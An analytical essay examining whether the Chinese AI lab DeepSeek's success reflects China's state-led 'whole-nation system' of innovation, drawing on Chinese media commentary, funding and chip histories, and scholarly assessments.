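# DeepSeek as a test of China's whole-nation system of innovation

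## What the whole-nation system is and how DeepSeek was founded

In the whole-nation system (举国体制), China's central state picks a goal and concentrates the country's people, money and institutions on it. The term covers both the nuclear weapons programme of the 1960s and the training of Olympic athletes. Under Xi Jinping the Communist Party has promoted an updated version, the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), which keeps central direction but gives companies and markets a stated role.

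DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence laboratory that Liang Wenfeng set up in 2023 with money from High-Flyer (幻方), the hedge fund he had co-founded. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed close to the best American systems at the time. Some Chinese state media linked this success to the new whole-nation system, although a private fund had paid for it. Whether they were right to do so depends first on what the term means.

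### From the atomic bomb to the lunar missions

In 1962, after the split with the Soviet Union, the Party created a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to oversee work on nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, describe the commission as a way to overcome bureaucratic fragmentation. Zhou ran both the commission, a Party organ, and the government, so he could make 26 ministries and some 900 other bodies work together, and the project had priority for the scarcest engineers and equipment. Between 1964 and 1970 China tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb and launched its first satellite, achievements that Chinese histories call "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星).

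Accounts differ on how inventive this was. Naughton and colleagues write that the early mobilisations relied heavily on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign technology. But Cheung (2025), one of those colleagues, argues in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that the weapons programmes mostly did original work, because China could not get foreign know-how. Both can be true, because Chinese engineers had to find their own way to build things that other countries had already shown to be possible.

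The new version grew out of 16 state "megaprojects" that ran from 2006 to 2020. Officials began using the new name for them in the 2010s, the Party's Central Committee formally adopted it in October 2019, and a Party commission under Xi defined it in September 2022. In Naughton and colleagues' translation, the system "targets key core technologies and 'bottleneck' areas", meaning mainly those where a foreign embargo would hurt. It also "leverages the decisive role of the market in resource allocation". The definition does not specify how the market can be decisive when the state sets the system's goals.

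The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, has set those goals since March 2023, when it replaced several coordinating groups under the government. It decides national research strategy, picks specific tasks and major projects, allocates national laboratories and other strategic resources to them, and promotes the integration of civilian and military research. Unlike the groups it replaced, it can issue regulations in its own name. Ding Xuexiang, Xi's former chief of staff, heads it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology is its secretariat.

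Companies take part mainly through "innovation consortia" (创新联合体). A government body names a target, usually a finished product, and makes one organisation responsible for reaching it. The lead organisation, most often a state-owned enterprise or research institute, brings in universities, laboratories and private firms under contracts with set targets and rewards. Sometimes the state publishes a technical problem and invites anyone to propose a solution. According to Cheung, the organisers of Chang'e-4, the mission that landed on the far side of the moon, took bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry.

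Private firms mostly play supporting roles. One consortium that Naughton and colleagues examined, for gallium nitride microwave devices (a kind of semiconductor used in 5G base stations and weapons), had 21 members under a centre belonging to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Only two of the 11 enterprises among them were private. One exception is the phone maker Xiaomi, which leads a smart-manufacturing consortium with more than 40 partners (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024, *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*). But central state-owned enterprises lead the two dozen central-level consortia that Cheung counts.

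According to Johnson's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, Xi has credited the new system with the Chang'e-4 and Chang'e-5 lunar missions. The official list of achievements also includes the BeiDou navigation satellites, the C919 airliner, work on quantum communications and the response to the pandemic. Groenewegen-Lau (2024) notes in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* that BeiDou and the C919 came out of the 2006–2020 megaprojects. They therefore belong to the new system only if it is backdated to well before the Party formally adopted it. The list also includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many projects failed under the same arrangements.

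### How to recognise the system in a given case

The state treats most details of its consortia as classified, and Naughton and colleagues had to piece their description together from scattered sources. It yields four features that an outsider can look for:

1. A central body chose the goal before the work began, and the goal was a particular product or technical achievement. Naming a whole field is not enough. The government added AI to its list of megaprojects in 2017, and if that sufficed, every Chinese AI company would qualify.
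2. The state directed money, people or equipment to that goal.
3. The state assembled the participants and decided who was in charge.
4. The participants answered to the state for the result, through contracts, targets or rewards.

Because of the secrecy, a documented order or contract would count for more than the lack of one.

Ordinary industrial policy is looser than the whole-nation system. A ministry subsidises a sector it favours, or a government body sets up a guidance fund, an investment fund that steers capital into industries the state wants to grow. The companies still decide what to build, and they compete with one another to sell it. Naughton, Xiao and Xu describe this sort of targeting as standard practice among Chinese policymakers and discuss it separately from the whole-nation system. General public goods, such as universities, the power grid and telecoms networks, resemble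 that system even less. Nobody built them to produce a language model, and they help DeepSeek's rivals and businesses in other industries as well as DeepSeek.

The boundaries of the whole-nation system are unclear. Groenewegen-Lau cites two professors, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who count the national fund for the chip industry as a precedent for the new system. Johnson includes local governments, policy banks and even venture capital platforms among the "social resources" that the Party brings into line. A definition that broad fits almost any successful Chinese company, so no case could count as evidence against the system.

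Some Chinese specialists want to limit the use of the whole-nation system. Naughton and colleagues report that Qin Wenbo of the Shanghai Academy of Sciences has warned against "excessive generalization" of the system. Li Zhe of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development says it generally does not suit innovation for market competition, or basic research where scientists explore freely.

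Groenewegen-Lau has a more basic doubt about whether the system can turn Chinese research into new products at all. Chinese policymakers speak of "two layers" (两张皮), with research institutes and universities in one, industry in the other, and little passing between them. China's output of highly cited papers and patents has grown without a matching rise in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. China does well at early research and at mass production, but struggles in between, when an invention has to be brought slowly to scale. Firms avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job, and many researchers feel no urgency about what industry needs.

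In principle, a determined state could force the layers to work together on a few priorities, as Zhou did. Groenewegen-Lau finds no public sign of such a shortlist, and considers the 50 or so priority technologies that other scholars have identified far too many to concentrate resources on. The lack of a public list proves little by itself, because the state keeps so much secret. But data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear priorities either, and this is stronger evidence, since a concentration of resources would be hard to hide there. The productivity figures are less telling, because productivity can stagnate for reasons unrelated to research.

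At the end of the brief, which the Washington International Trade Association reposted in full, Groenewegen-Lau predicted that the system would do best where China could emulate an established technology, such as atomic bombs, navigation satellites or high-speed rail. Solar panels and digital platforms had owed much more to private entrepreneurs, and AI would also need corporate initiative. Groenewegen-Lau thought it unlikely that the system would spur entrepreneurs of that kind. In February 2024, when the brief made this forecast, DeepSeek was less than a year old and little known outside the field.

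### DeepSeek up to January 2025

High-Flyer started in 2015 as a quantitative fund, which trades using mathematical models, and by 2021 it had grown to 100 billion yuan. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, reports that it spent about 200 million yuan on a first cluster of 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), then 1 billion yuan in 2021 on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang told Yu that a few GPUs would have been enough for investing alone, and that he bought so many mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. The timing was lucky, because the United States had not yet imposed export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

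The second cluster also shows that the company economised early. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's own account of the machine, explains that the company bought a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots and wrote software to speed up communication between the chips. Each server reached about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system for about 60% of the price.

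High-Flyer announced the name DeepSeek in May 2023. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, date the company's founding to July of that year. Its stated aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across all kinds of tasks, and it had no plan to build consumer products. This put off investors. Liang said in Yu's interview that venture capitalists wanted a quick commercial return and a way to sell their stakes, so High-Flyer funded the company from its research budget. Liang hired mostly people who had just graduated or were a year or two out of university. In July 2024 he told Waves, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money and that the real obstacle was the ban on advanced chips.

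Two months earlier DeepSeek had released V2, the model that made its name in China. V2 cost users as little as 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much of the saving came from reducing the model's working memory. A language model normally stores a large set of numbers for every token it has already processed. V2 stored a compressed version and reconstructed what it needed, which reduced this memory to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon lowered their own prices. Liang insisted to Waves that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and still made a small profit, as ChinaTalk reports. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, later judged that the company was selling at cost to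 win market share.

V3 followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters so anyone can download and run it.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training cost that became famous, $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The model was trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the export controls. Nearly all of the GPU hours went into the main run, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

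As the price of one training run, this is believable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked it with the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

For a model of this design, Epoch AI concluded, DeepSeek's numbers are "if anything high".

The figure badly understates what it cost to build DeepSeek. The report itself says that it excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data before the final run. The figure also leaves out salaries and, apparently, the cost of an early R1-series model that DeepSeek used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did not rent its chips by the hour, and its 2021 cluster alone had cost around $150 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than 25 times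 the headline figure.

How much hardware the company had by early 2025 is disputed. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Chinese AI researchers and investors at a closed meeting that January dismissed the figure of 50,000, according to notes translated by Schneider and colleagues. From public information, they counted 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Neither estimate was based on an inventory from DeepSeek. Both are consistent with the V3 run, which needed only 2,048 chips. Even at the lower count, the company's hardware would have been worth far more than $5.6 million.

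DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and DeepSeek built it on V3. The company's paper reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests, according to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates the two as on a par in reasoning. Patel and colleagues agreed that R1 matched o1 in reasoning but found it worse in many other cases, and pointed out that DeepSeek had left out the benchmarks where R1 did not lead. They were still impressed that the company had caught up within months of o1's announcement.

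Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of January DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store. Investors began to wonder whether AI companies would need so many expensive chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day, a record. TechSpot attributed the fall to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources that big American companies use. But the $5.6 million was the cost of V3's final training run, and the R1 paper did not give the amount of computing used for R1.

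## What Chinese state media, officials and commentators said DeepSeek proved

Within weeks of R1's release, Chinese newspapers, officials and academics offered many explanations for DeepSeek's success, but they rarely named the whole-nation system. State media usually credited things the state provides, such as universities, telecoms networks and help for new companies, without claiming that a central plan had produced the model. Other writers credited open-source software, or private entrepreneurs in a city whose officials mostly left them alone.

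### The country's "advantages"

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, made one of the broadest cases for the state in an editorial on 20 February 2025. Chen Weiting quoted it at length for the Taiwanese financial site Anue. The editorial said DeepSeek reflected China's particular advantages in technology and had not appeared suddenly. The advantages it listed were a huge market, policies that support innovative companies, openness to competition, talent from strong education and research, a complete manufacturing chain for applying new inventions, and secure infrastructure. It also cited China's 250 million users of generative AI and its 60% share of the world's 5G base stations, and used DeepSeek to argue that the Chinese economy has not peaked.

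Policy support comes closest to the whole-nation system of the items on this list, but even that sounds more like ordinary industrial policy. Openness to competition runs counter to the system. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals also had most of the other advantages, so the list could at most explain why some Chinese company was likely to get near the frontier.

Chinese commentary often credited education. Global Times' *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* attributed the team's achievements to school reforms and two decades of growing investment in universities, and called the change "no accident". Xuenan Wang of the China National Academy of Educational Sciences drew a similar lesson in an article titled *DeepSeek's Chinese-Style Innovation Restores China's Educational Confidence* (2025). Bloggers agreed, and DT Next's *What DeepSeek's success says about China's ability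 to nurture talent* quotes a headline declaring that "our education is awesome". It also notes that, according to Liang, everyone on the core team had attended university in China.

The "national innovation system" (国家创新体系) is easy to mistake for the whole-nation system in translation. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, discussed it and DeepSeek in *数字技术革命下国家创新体系的演进* (2025). The idea, which Liu took from the economist Christopher Freeman, refers to the relations among a country's companies, universities and public bodies, so the United States has such a system too. Liu mainly argued that DeepSeek is pushing China's innovation system to become more open, with established research institutes and AI-driven discovery complementing each other, and did not argue that the system had produced DeepSeek.

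### Open source

On 10 February China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, reprinted a commentary from the 21st Century Business Herald. *Rise of DeepSeek sheds light on Chinese AI path* (2025) described the model as "standing on the shoulders of giants" and its method as "independent innovation + open collaboration", a formula that allows for national pride while admitting a debt to foreign technology. According to the commentary, DeepSeek had combined the resources of universities, companies and open-source communities, and so avoided the inefficiency of working behind closed doors.

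In *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, published in the official Science and Technology Daily, Yu Haoyuan (2025) used openness as a diplomatic argument, contrasting DeepSeek with the "monopolies" of Western AI. Yu cited the Indonesian education company Ruangguru, which could afford to let its tutoring chatbot remember more of each student's history because DeepSeek was cheap to run. Yu also noted that China had signed the statement on inclusive AI at the Paris summit the same month, while the United States and Britain had not. Both examples concern who benefited from the models after their release, so they are little evidence of how DeepSeek managed to build them.

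In a more technical account in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu Yanjun, deputy director of the academy's Institute of Software, wrote that DeepSeek had used software to make up for hardware (以软补硬) (Wu, 2025). To show how much software can matter, Wu cited an example from MIT researchers in which multiplying two large matrices took about seven hours with a simple Python program and 0.41 seconds with code written to make full use of the processor, a speedup of more than 60,000 times. DeepSeek had sped up training partly by programming in PTX, a language close to the machine code of Nvidia's chips. Because DeepSeek then made the model freely available, it spread quickly, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon could adapt their hardware to it.

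Wu then listed the parts of this that China does not control. DeepSeek's work depended on PyTorch, a programming framework from Meta, and on Nvidia's CUDA software, which includes PTX. Like most Chinese open-source AI projects, DeepSeek published its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Wu recommended building Chinese counterparts to GitHub and to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developing AI chips on the open RISC-V design. Wu insisted that the aim was not a closed system. But the new whole-nation system is supposed to work from lists of foreign bottlenecks like this one, so praise for open source can become a case for more state projects. Wu's institute has been running such projects since 2019 and would presumably be a candidate for more.

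Others saw DeepSeek's openness as almost the opposite of a national campaign. In the Chinese journal E-Government, Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong described DeepSeek as a small, young team challenging global capital and the technology giants. Qiu wrote that by publishing its work, the team had upset Western stereotypes of Eastern culture as collective, conservative and closed.

### Liang's own account

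Liang had explained his approach before R1 existed, in the July 2024 Waves interview that ChinaTalk translated. People often said that Chinese AI was a year or two behind, he said, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He argued that for thirty years Chinese companies had let others invent and had made money from applications. Now that China was richer, he wanted it to contribute instead of "freeriding". He thought the country lacked confidence rather than capital, and did not know how to organise talented people to produce something new.

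> "More investments do not equal more innovation."

If they did, he went on, the big firms would already have monopolised it.

Liang described DeepSeek as "entirely bottom-up". Researchers had no fixed roles, and anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without asking for approval. The memory-saving technique in V2 began with one young researcher who wanted to design an alternative to the standard method. The company formed a team, which spent months making it work. Liang said management did allocate resources from the top once an idea showed promise.

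The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, said Liang sometimes sounded like Friedrich Hayek, the economist who described market competition as a process of discovery. This reads too much into the interview, because Liang was explaining how he ran a company and did not tell the government what to do. He also said that Nvidia owed its lead to the whole Western technical community and industry working together, and that Chinese AI needed a similar ecosystem. An official who favours coordination could quote that passage in support.

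In UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, the media scholar Wanning Sun found little in Liang's interviews to suggest that he wanted to be the "poster child" for nation-building, though he did say that China needed people at the technical frontier.

Some Chinese publications focused on DeepSeek's private funding. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, reported that DeepSeek had survived without any of the top investors. In *What insights does DeepSeek offer for China's economy*, a column for the business magazine Caixin, Chen Changhua (2025) took the hedge fund's role as a sign of what finance could contribute to technology. In discussion notes in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*, Chinese AI insiders suggested that quantitative trading was, in a way, DeepSeek's business model and let the company treat revenue as a low priority.

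### Hangzhou's "six little dragons"

The argument about private initiative soon turned to Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Early in 2025 the media grouped DeepSeek with five other young companies there as the "six little dragons" (六小龙). Unitree and Deep Robotics make robots, Game Science made the video game Black Myth: Wukong, BrainCo works on brain–computer interfaces, and Manycore Tech makes spatial design software.

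China Daily's *Innovation flourishes in good business environment* (2025) credited the city's "high degree of marketization" and its many private firms. *民营企业创新驱动高质量发展*, by Guo (2025) of Zhejiang University, also presented the six as a lesson in innovation by private enterprise. In *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree*, Qian reports the business commentator Qin Shuo's argument that companies like DeepSeek succeeded by spotting unmet needs in the market, without relying on state research institutes or technology giants. But Liang is an odd example of a founder responding to market demand, because he put research before revenue and had no plans for consumer products.

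Official outlets gave local government a larger role. Xinhua's *六小龙闹海* (2025) listed Hangzhou's commitments, including raising its science and technology budget by at least 15% a year. A science official there called the result a "tropical rainforest" for start-ups. Industry figures interviewed by Luo (2025) for *破解“杭州六小龙”腾飞密码* in the China Securities Journal combined the two views. The technology executive Liu Yu, for example, attributed Hangzhou's "six little dragons" to both natural growth and long cultivation.

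The most concrete accounts of official help are about Hangzhou's other "dragons". According to Huanqiu's *杭州为何能诞生“六小龙”*, the district where Game Science started offered games companies rent subsidies of up to 100% for three years, and an investment from Hangzhou rescued Unitree when it ran out of money before delivering a product. Qian adds that officials helped Unitree protect its patents and arranged daily meal deliveries for Game Science. These cases don't show that DeepSeek got the same help.

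Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Hangzhou did well partly because it had fewer resources. It has fewer elite universities than Beijing or Shanghai, attracted less venture capital and has no great industrial base, so its officials courted private companies and liked to call themselves "waiters" (店小二). Qian suggests that DeepSeek might not have had room to emerge if the city had mattered more to the state. This claim is hard to test, and Beijing is a counterexample, because Zhipu and Moonshot, two of DeepSeek's main rivals, developed there.

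DeepSeek's success persuaded some officials in other local governments to pay more attention to markets and others to spend more on public research. On 7 February the official media platform of neighbouring Jiangsu province ran a series asking why its capital, Nanjing, could not produce its own "six little dragons". It concluded that Nanjing's companies were not sensitive enough to customers, though it still counted their close ties to government as a strength. The government of Jinan observed that Hangzhou invested in more than national champions, and warned against copying another city's model wholesale. Hefei's official newspaper asked on its front page what Hefei had that could compare with DeepSeek, and the city's response included more money for its leading university.

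### Warnings against triumphalism

Much of the first reaction was about the United States, not how China organises research. Baptista and Diviggiano of Reuters quoted a military commentator, Chen Xi, who said American containment of Chinese technology had "completely failed". In the same report, they described a more careful essay by the publicity department of the Party's Zhejiang committee. More than 100,000 people read the essay, in which the department urged readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism", in the reporters' translation.

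Pekingnology's full translation, *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), instead renders the phrase as "a narrow, competitive mindset". The phrase appears in a passage about sharing technology with the rest of the world. The department's warning about boasting comes earlier, where it criticised people who swing between declaring China "light-years ahead" and "decades behind". It still maintained that China could match, and sometimes surpass, what others could do.

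Its practical advice, fairly liberal for a propaganda office, was that the authorities should trust young scientists, remove the barriers that keep people from moving between universities, institutes and companies, and give leading companies more control over resources for innovation. The last change would shift some power away from the state, but only to companies that already lead.

Zheng Yongnian is a prominent adviser to Beijing who heads the public policy school at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus. The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* reports a February 2025 post in which Zheng called excessive nationalism harmful and listed what DeepSeek had not changed. Zheng wrote that the United States still led in AI overall and that China could not make the most advanced chips. China's data was also fragmented, in Zheng's view,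 because its internet was not very open and its companies and government departments did not share data. Zheng blamed overregulation for driving talent abroad and asked for a moderate loosening, but still wanted the state to make it national policy that AI models be open source.

Xinmin Weekly cautioned in the same month that building a model about as good as OpenAI's was "far from" surpassing it, and that the real test for Liang would be to release the next generation first.

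### What China's leaders did

Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a symposium on government policy held on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. State television showed Liang among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile carried by Fidelity. The invitation must have gone out before R1 made him famous abroad, so officials had already noticed the company's earlier models.

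On 17 February Xi held his first symposium with private entrepreneurs in more than six years. BBC Chinese's *杭州六小龙* (2025) reports that Liang attended and that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke. In Modern Diplomacy's *DeepSeek, Mandarin and Alphabet?*, the China scholar Hemant Adlakha interpreted Xi's handshakes as an admission that the Party's legitimacy would increasingly depend on companies it does not directly control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later cited DeepSeek at the annual session of parliament as a symbol of Chinese innovation.

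At a Politburo study session on AI in April, Xi called on the country to make full use of the new whole-nation system, rely on itself and concentrate on applications. Although he was giving instructions for future work rather than explaining DeepSeek, his remarks make Adlakha's interpretation look too strong. Xi honoured private founders in February and called for national mobilisation two months later, and the official definition of the new system, which includes a role for markets, allows both.

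### What critics could print

Censorship makes it hard to tell how widely Chinese writers shared these views. Sana Hashmi of the Taiwan-Asia Exchange Foundation wrote in ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025) that even discussions of DeepSeek's limitations were censored on Chinese platforms. Private companies do most of the deleting, as ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains, and they remove some posts for their own reasons, so a missing post does not prove that the government objected to it.

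Zheng's post shows that an establishment scholar could complain about overregulation, but sharper criticism appeared abroad, including in two articles published in Australia. In *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*, published by a university there, Sun and Zhang (2025) wrote that the lesson for Beijing was that "excessive control kills innovation", and recalled the crackdown on Alibaba and other technology companies. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) blamed China's economic governance for weak demand, overcapacity and deflation, which they expect to hold the country back whatever DeepSeek achieves. If few people inside China wrote in these terms, that is poor evidence that they disagreed, because public criticism there is limited. Liang works under the same limits, so his silence about the state is also poor evidence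 of what he thinks of it.

### The "DeepSeek moment" in 2026

In December 2025, the organisers of an annual language survey chose DeepSeek as China's domestic term of the year (Xinmin Weekly, 2026). By July 2026, People's Daily Online was using "DeepSeek moment" for low-cost Chinese breakthroughs in general.

People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) objects to Western comparisons of DeepSeek to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which set off a military and space race. It instead traces the DeepSeek moment to "thousands of years of Chinese civilizational thought", particularly ideals of harmony and shared benefit, and illustrates these ideals with statements by Xi. Yu made a similar case for openness in 2025, but used downloads and foreign users as evidence. The Global Times had pointed to networks, factories and universities, which are more concrete than civilizational ideals.

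The article also lists AI with aerospace and quantum communications, whose successes the Party does credit to the whole-nation system. A reader could easily conclude that AI's success came from the same system, although the article never argues this.

Ancient culture is the weakest of these explanations, because China had the same ancient culture during the thirty years when, by Liang's account, its companies mostly followed others. It doesn't explain DeepSeek's openness either, since Zheng had complained that many Chinese companies built their products on Western open-source software and then kept the results closed.

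## How much the Chinese state contributed to DeepSeek

Two opposing arguments lie behind most of this commentary. In the first, which its supporters rarely spell out, DeepSeek vindicates the whole-nation system:

1. DeepSeek reached the frontier of AI.
2. It relied on things that the Chinese state supplied.
3. It would have failed without them.

In the second, DeepSeek complicates the case for the system:

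1. The whole-nation system means that the central state selects a project and funds it.
2. Before R1, the state had neither selected nor funded DeepSeek.
3. The AI companies that the state did favour failed to get there first.

### Objections to both arguments

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 only in reasoning, and months later, so "reached the frontier" is a slight overstatement, but R1 still came close enough to need explaining. DeepSeek almost certainly relies on the state, but this hardly distinguishes it from American AI companies, which also hire graduates of publicly funded universities. Their hiring isn't taken as evidence that the United States has a whole-nation system.

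The argument that DeepSeek owes its success to the whole-nation system depends mostly on the claim that the company would have failed without the state, which nobody can test directly. Even if that claim is true, DeepSeek could have depended on state help that had nothing to do with the whole-nation system. Supporters can count every kind of state support as part of the system, but with a definition that broad, no case could refute their argument.

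A defender of the system can answer the second argument by saying that the official definition gives the market a "decisive role", so a private company spending its own money is how the new system is meant to work. This fits the definition's wording but not the known consortia, in which the state still names the target and picks the leader. The defender could also say that the state helped DeepSeek in secret, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

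### Money

Before R1, DeepSeek's known funding came from High-Flyer's research budget. In *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, JS Tan concludes that the company had received no direct state support. Tan, a doctoral researcher at MIT who studies the political economy of innovation, calls DeepSeek an outlier and thinks it is too early to count its success as a success for China's innovation system.

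Scanlon (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, makes the best case on the other side. Ruby Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the Chinese government spent a decade building an ecosystem of subsidies, research grants and public contracts, and that DeepSeek was its product. The article describes several kinds of support:

- At least 17 provinces, including DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang, promised AI start-ups vouchers for computing worth up to about $300,000 per company.
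- By 2022 China had more than 2,100 government guidance funds with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, although many fell short of their targets.
- Cities pay AI companies to build public systems, such as Hangzhou's City Brain, which manages traffic.
- In December 2023 the Zhejiang authorities named DeepSeek a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and research grants.

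Of these, Scanlon ties only the high-tech status to DeepSeek, and doesn't say how much the company gained from it. A lower tax rate saves little money for a company with little profit. Even a full voucher would have paid for only about a twentieth of V3's final training run, or 0.2% of the cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021. Scanlon also cites a Bank of China plan to put 1 trillion yuan into the AI industry over five years, but the bank announced it three days after R1 came out.

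The guidance funds even count somewhat against Scanlon's argument. Scanlon says they matter because basic AI research is too risky and too far from a product for most private investors. DeepSeek fit that description in 2023, but a private investor, High-Flyer, took the risk.

The Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?*, by Jessie Yin, makes a more modest version of the ecosystem argument. Yin accepts that DeepSeek, unlike Huawei or the carmaker BYD, received no extensive direct benefits from the government, but thinks it gained from the general growth of Chinese research. She cites the research firm Rhodium Group's estimate that government grants, off-budget financing and tax incentives covered about 60% of China's research and development spending in 2020. The 18% given for the United States includes only federal funding, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still,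 the Chinese state clearly pays for a great deal of research, and DeepSeek could use the results and hire the researchers without receiving a grant.

### Staff

The state's contribution is clearest in DeepSeek's staff. According to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), the team included graduates of Tsinghua and Peking, both public universities, as well as doctoral students. DeepSeek could not have existed in anything like this form without Chinese universities, so as far as staffing goes, the claim that it would have failed without the state is plausible.

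Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney made a stronger claim. She told Times Higher Education that many team members had worked on "national-level AI initiatives", and named Tsinghua's AIR lab and Peking University's Wang Xuan Institute as examples. The article doesn't say how many people had done so or what they worked on. If Zhang is right, some of DeepSeek's researchers were trained partly on state projects. That is a closer link to the state than a degree, but it wouldn't mean the state assigned them to DeepSeek. Two days earlier, in the article where Sun and Zhang warned Beijing against excessive control, Zhang had treated the same home-trained staff as part of a success for private entrepreneurs.

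Scanlon notes that Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, was the second-largest beneficiary of a national research programme that had paid out $3 billion, but Scanlon doesn't connect any of that money to DeepSeek's work.

Public universities also trained the staff of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, so that training cannot explain why DeepSeek did better. Tan credits the way DeepSeek treated its staff. It had only about 150 employees, paid more than ByteDance, and did without the weekly reports, performance targets and internal contests that are common at Chinese technology companies. Much of this account comes from interviews with Liang, and successful founders tend to credit their management style. DeepSeek's early stock of chips could explain as much of its advantage.

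### Chips

High-Flyer bought its chips from an American company with its own money. In 2021, only four other companies in China, including giants such as Alibaba, had a comparable number of high-performance chips, according to cnyes' *【DeepSeek】DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒的故事*, a Chinese-language repost of an Economist profile.

How DeepSeek got its later chips is less certain. Tan quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival American company Anthropic, who thought DeepSeek had bought many of them legally but some had very likely been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls. Neither account involves the Chinese state supplying the chips.

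Chips are also the kind of foreign bottleneck that the new whole-nation system is supposed to remove. Yet after years of state investment in Chinese semiconductors, DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia chips to train its models. Yin thought DeepSeek might be using Huawei's Ascend chips to answer users' questions. If so, an industry that the state has supported heavily made a real contribution, but only after the models were trained.

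### The 2021 crackdown

Scanlon and Tan write that High-Flyer turned to AI after Beijing cracked down on speculative trading in 2021. Scanlon adds that the fund wanted to align itself with the government's priorities. If so, the state influenced DeepSeek's origins more than the company's lack of state funding suggests.

But High-Flyer had started spending on AI before the crackdown. The Economist profile dates the fund's first deep-learning platform to 2019. The fund did have trouble with regulators, who believed that quantitative traders profited from market crashes, and the money it managed shrank quickly in the second half of 2021. The crackdown may therefore have made trading less attractive and AI research more so, without giving Liang the idea.

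Even if the crackdown was decisive, the state discouraged one use of High-Flyer's money without choosing the next one. Supporters of the whole-nation system could therefore hardly claim DeepSeek as a planned result, though critics can't say that the state simply left Liang alone.

### Zhipu

Tan contrasts DeepSeek with Zhipu, a Beijing company that also builds large language models. Zhipu's backers include an investment vehicle of the Zhongguancun technology district, as well as Tencent and Alibaba, which China's State Council has named to the "national AI team". Zhipu also hired experienced people from established companies, including a veteran of Microsoft and Alibaba, but R1 came from DeepSeek, which preferred new graduates.

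This is good evidence that state money was not necessary, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The two companies differed in their chips, founders and hiring as well as their funding, so comparing them can't separate these causes. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, points out in a note to Tan's article that hiring veterans worked very well for China's chipmakers. Schneider thinks AI may be unusual because the field had changed so much that experience mattered less.

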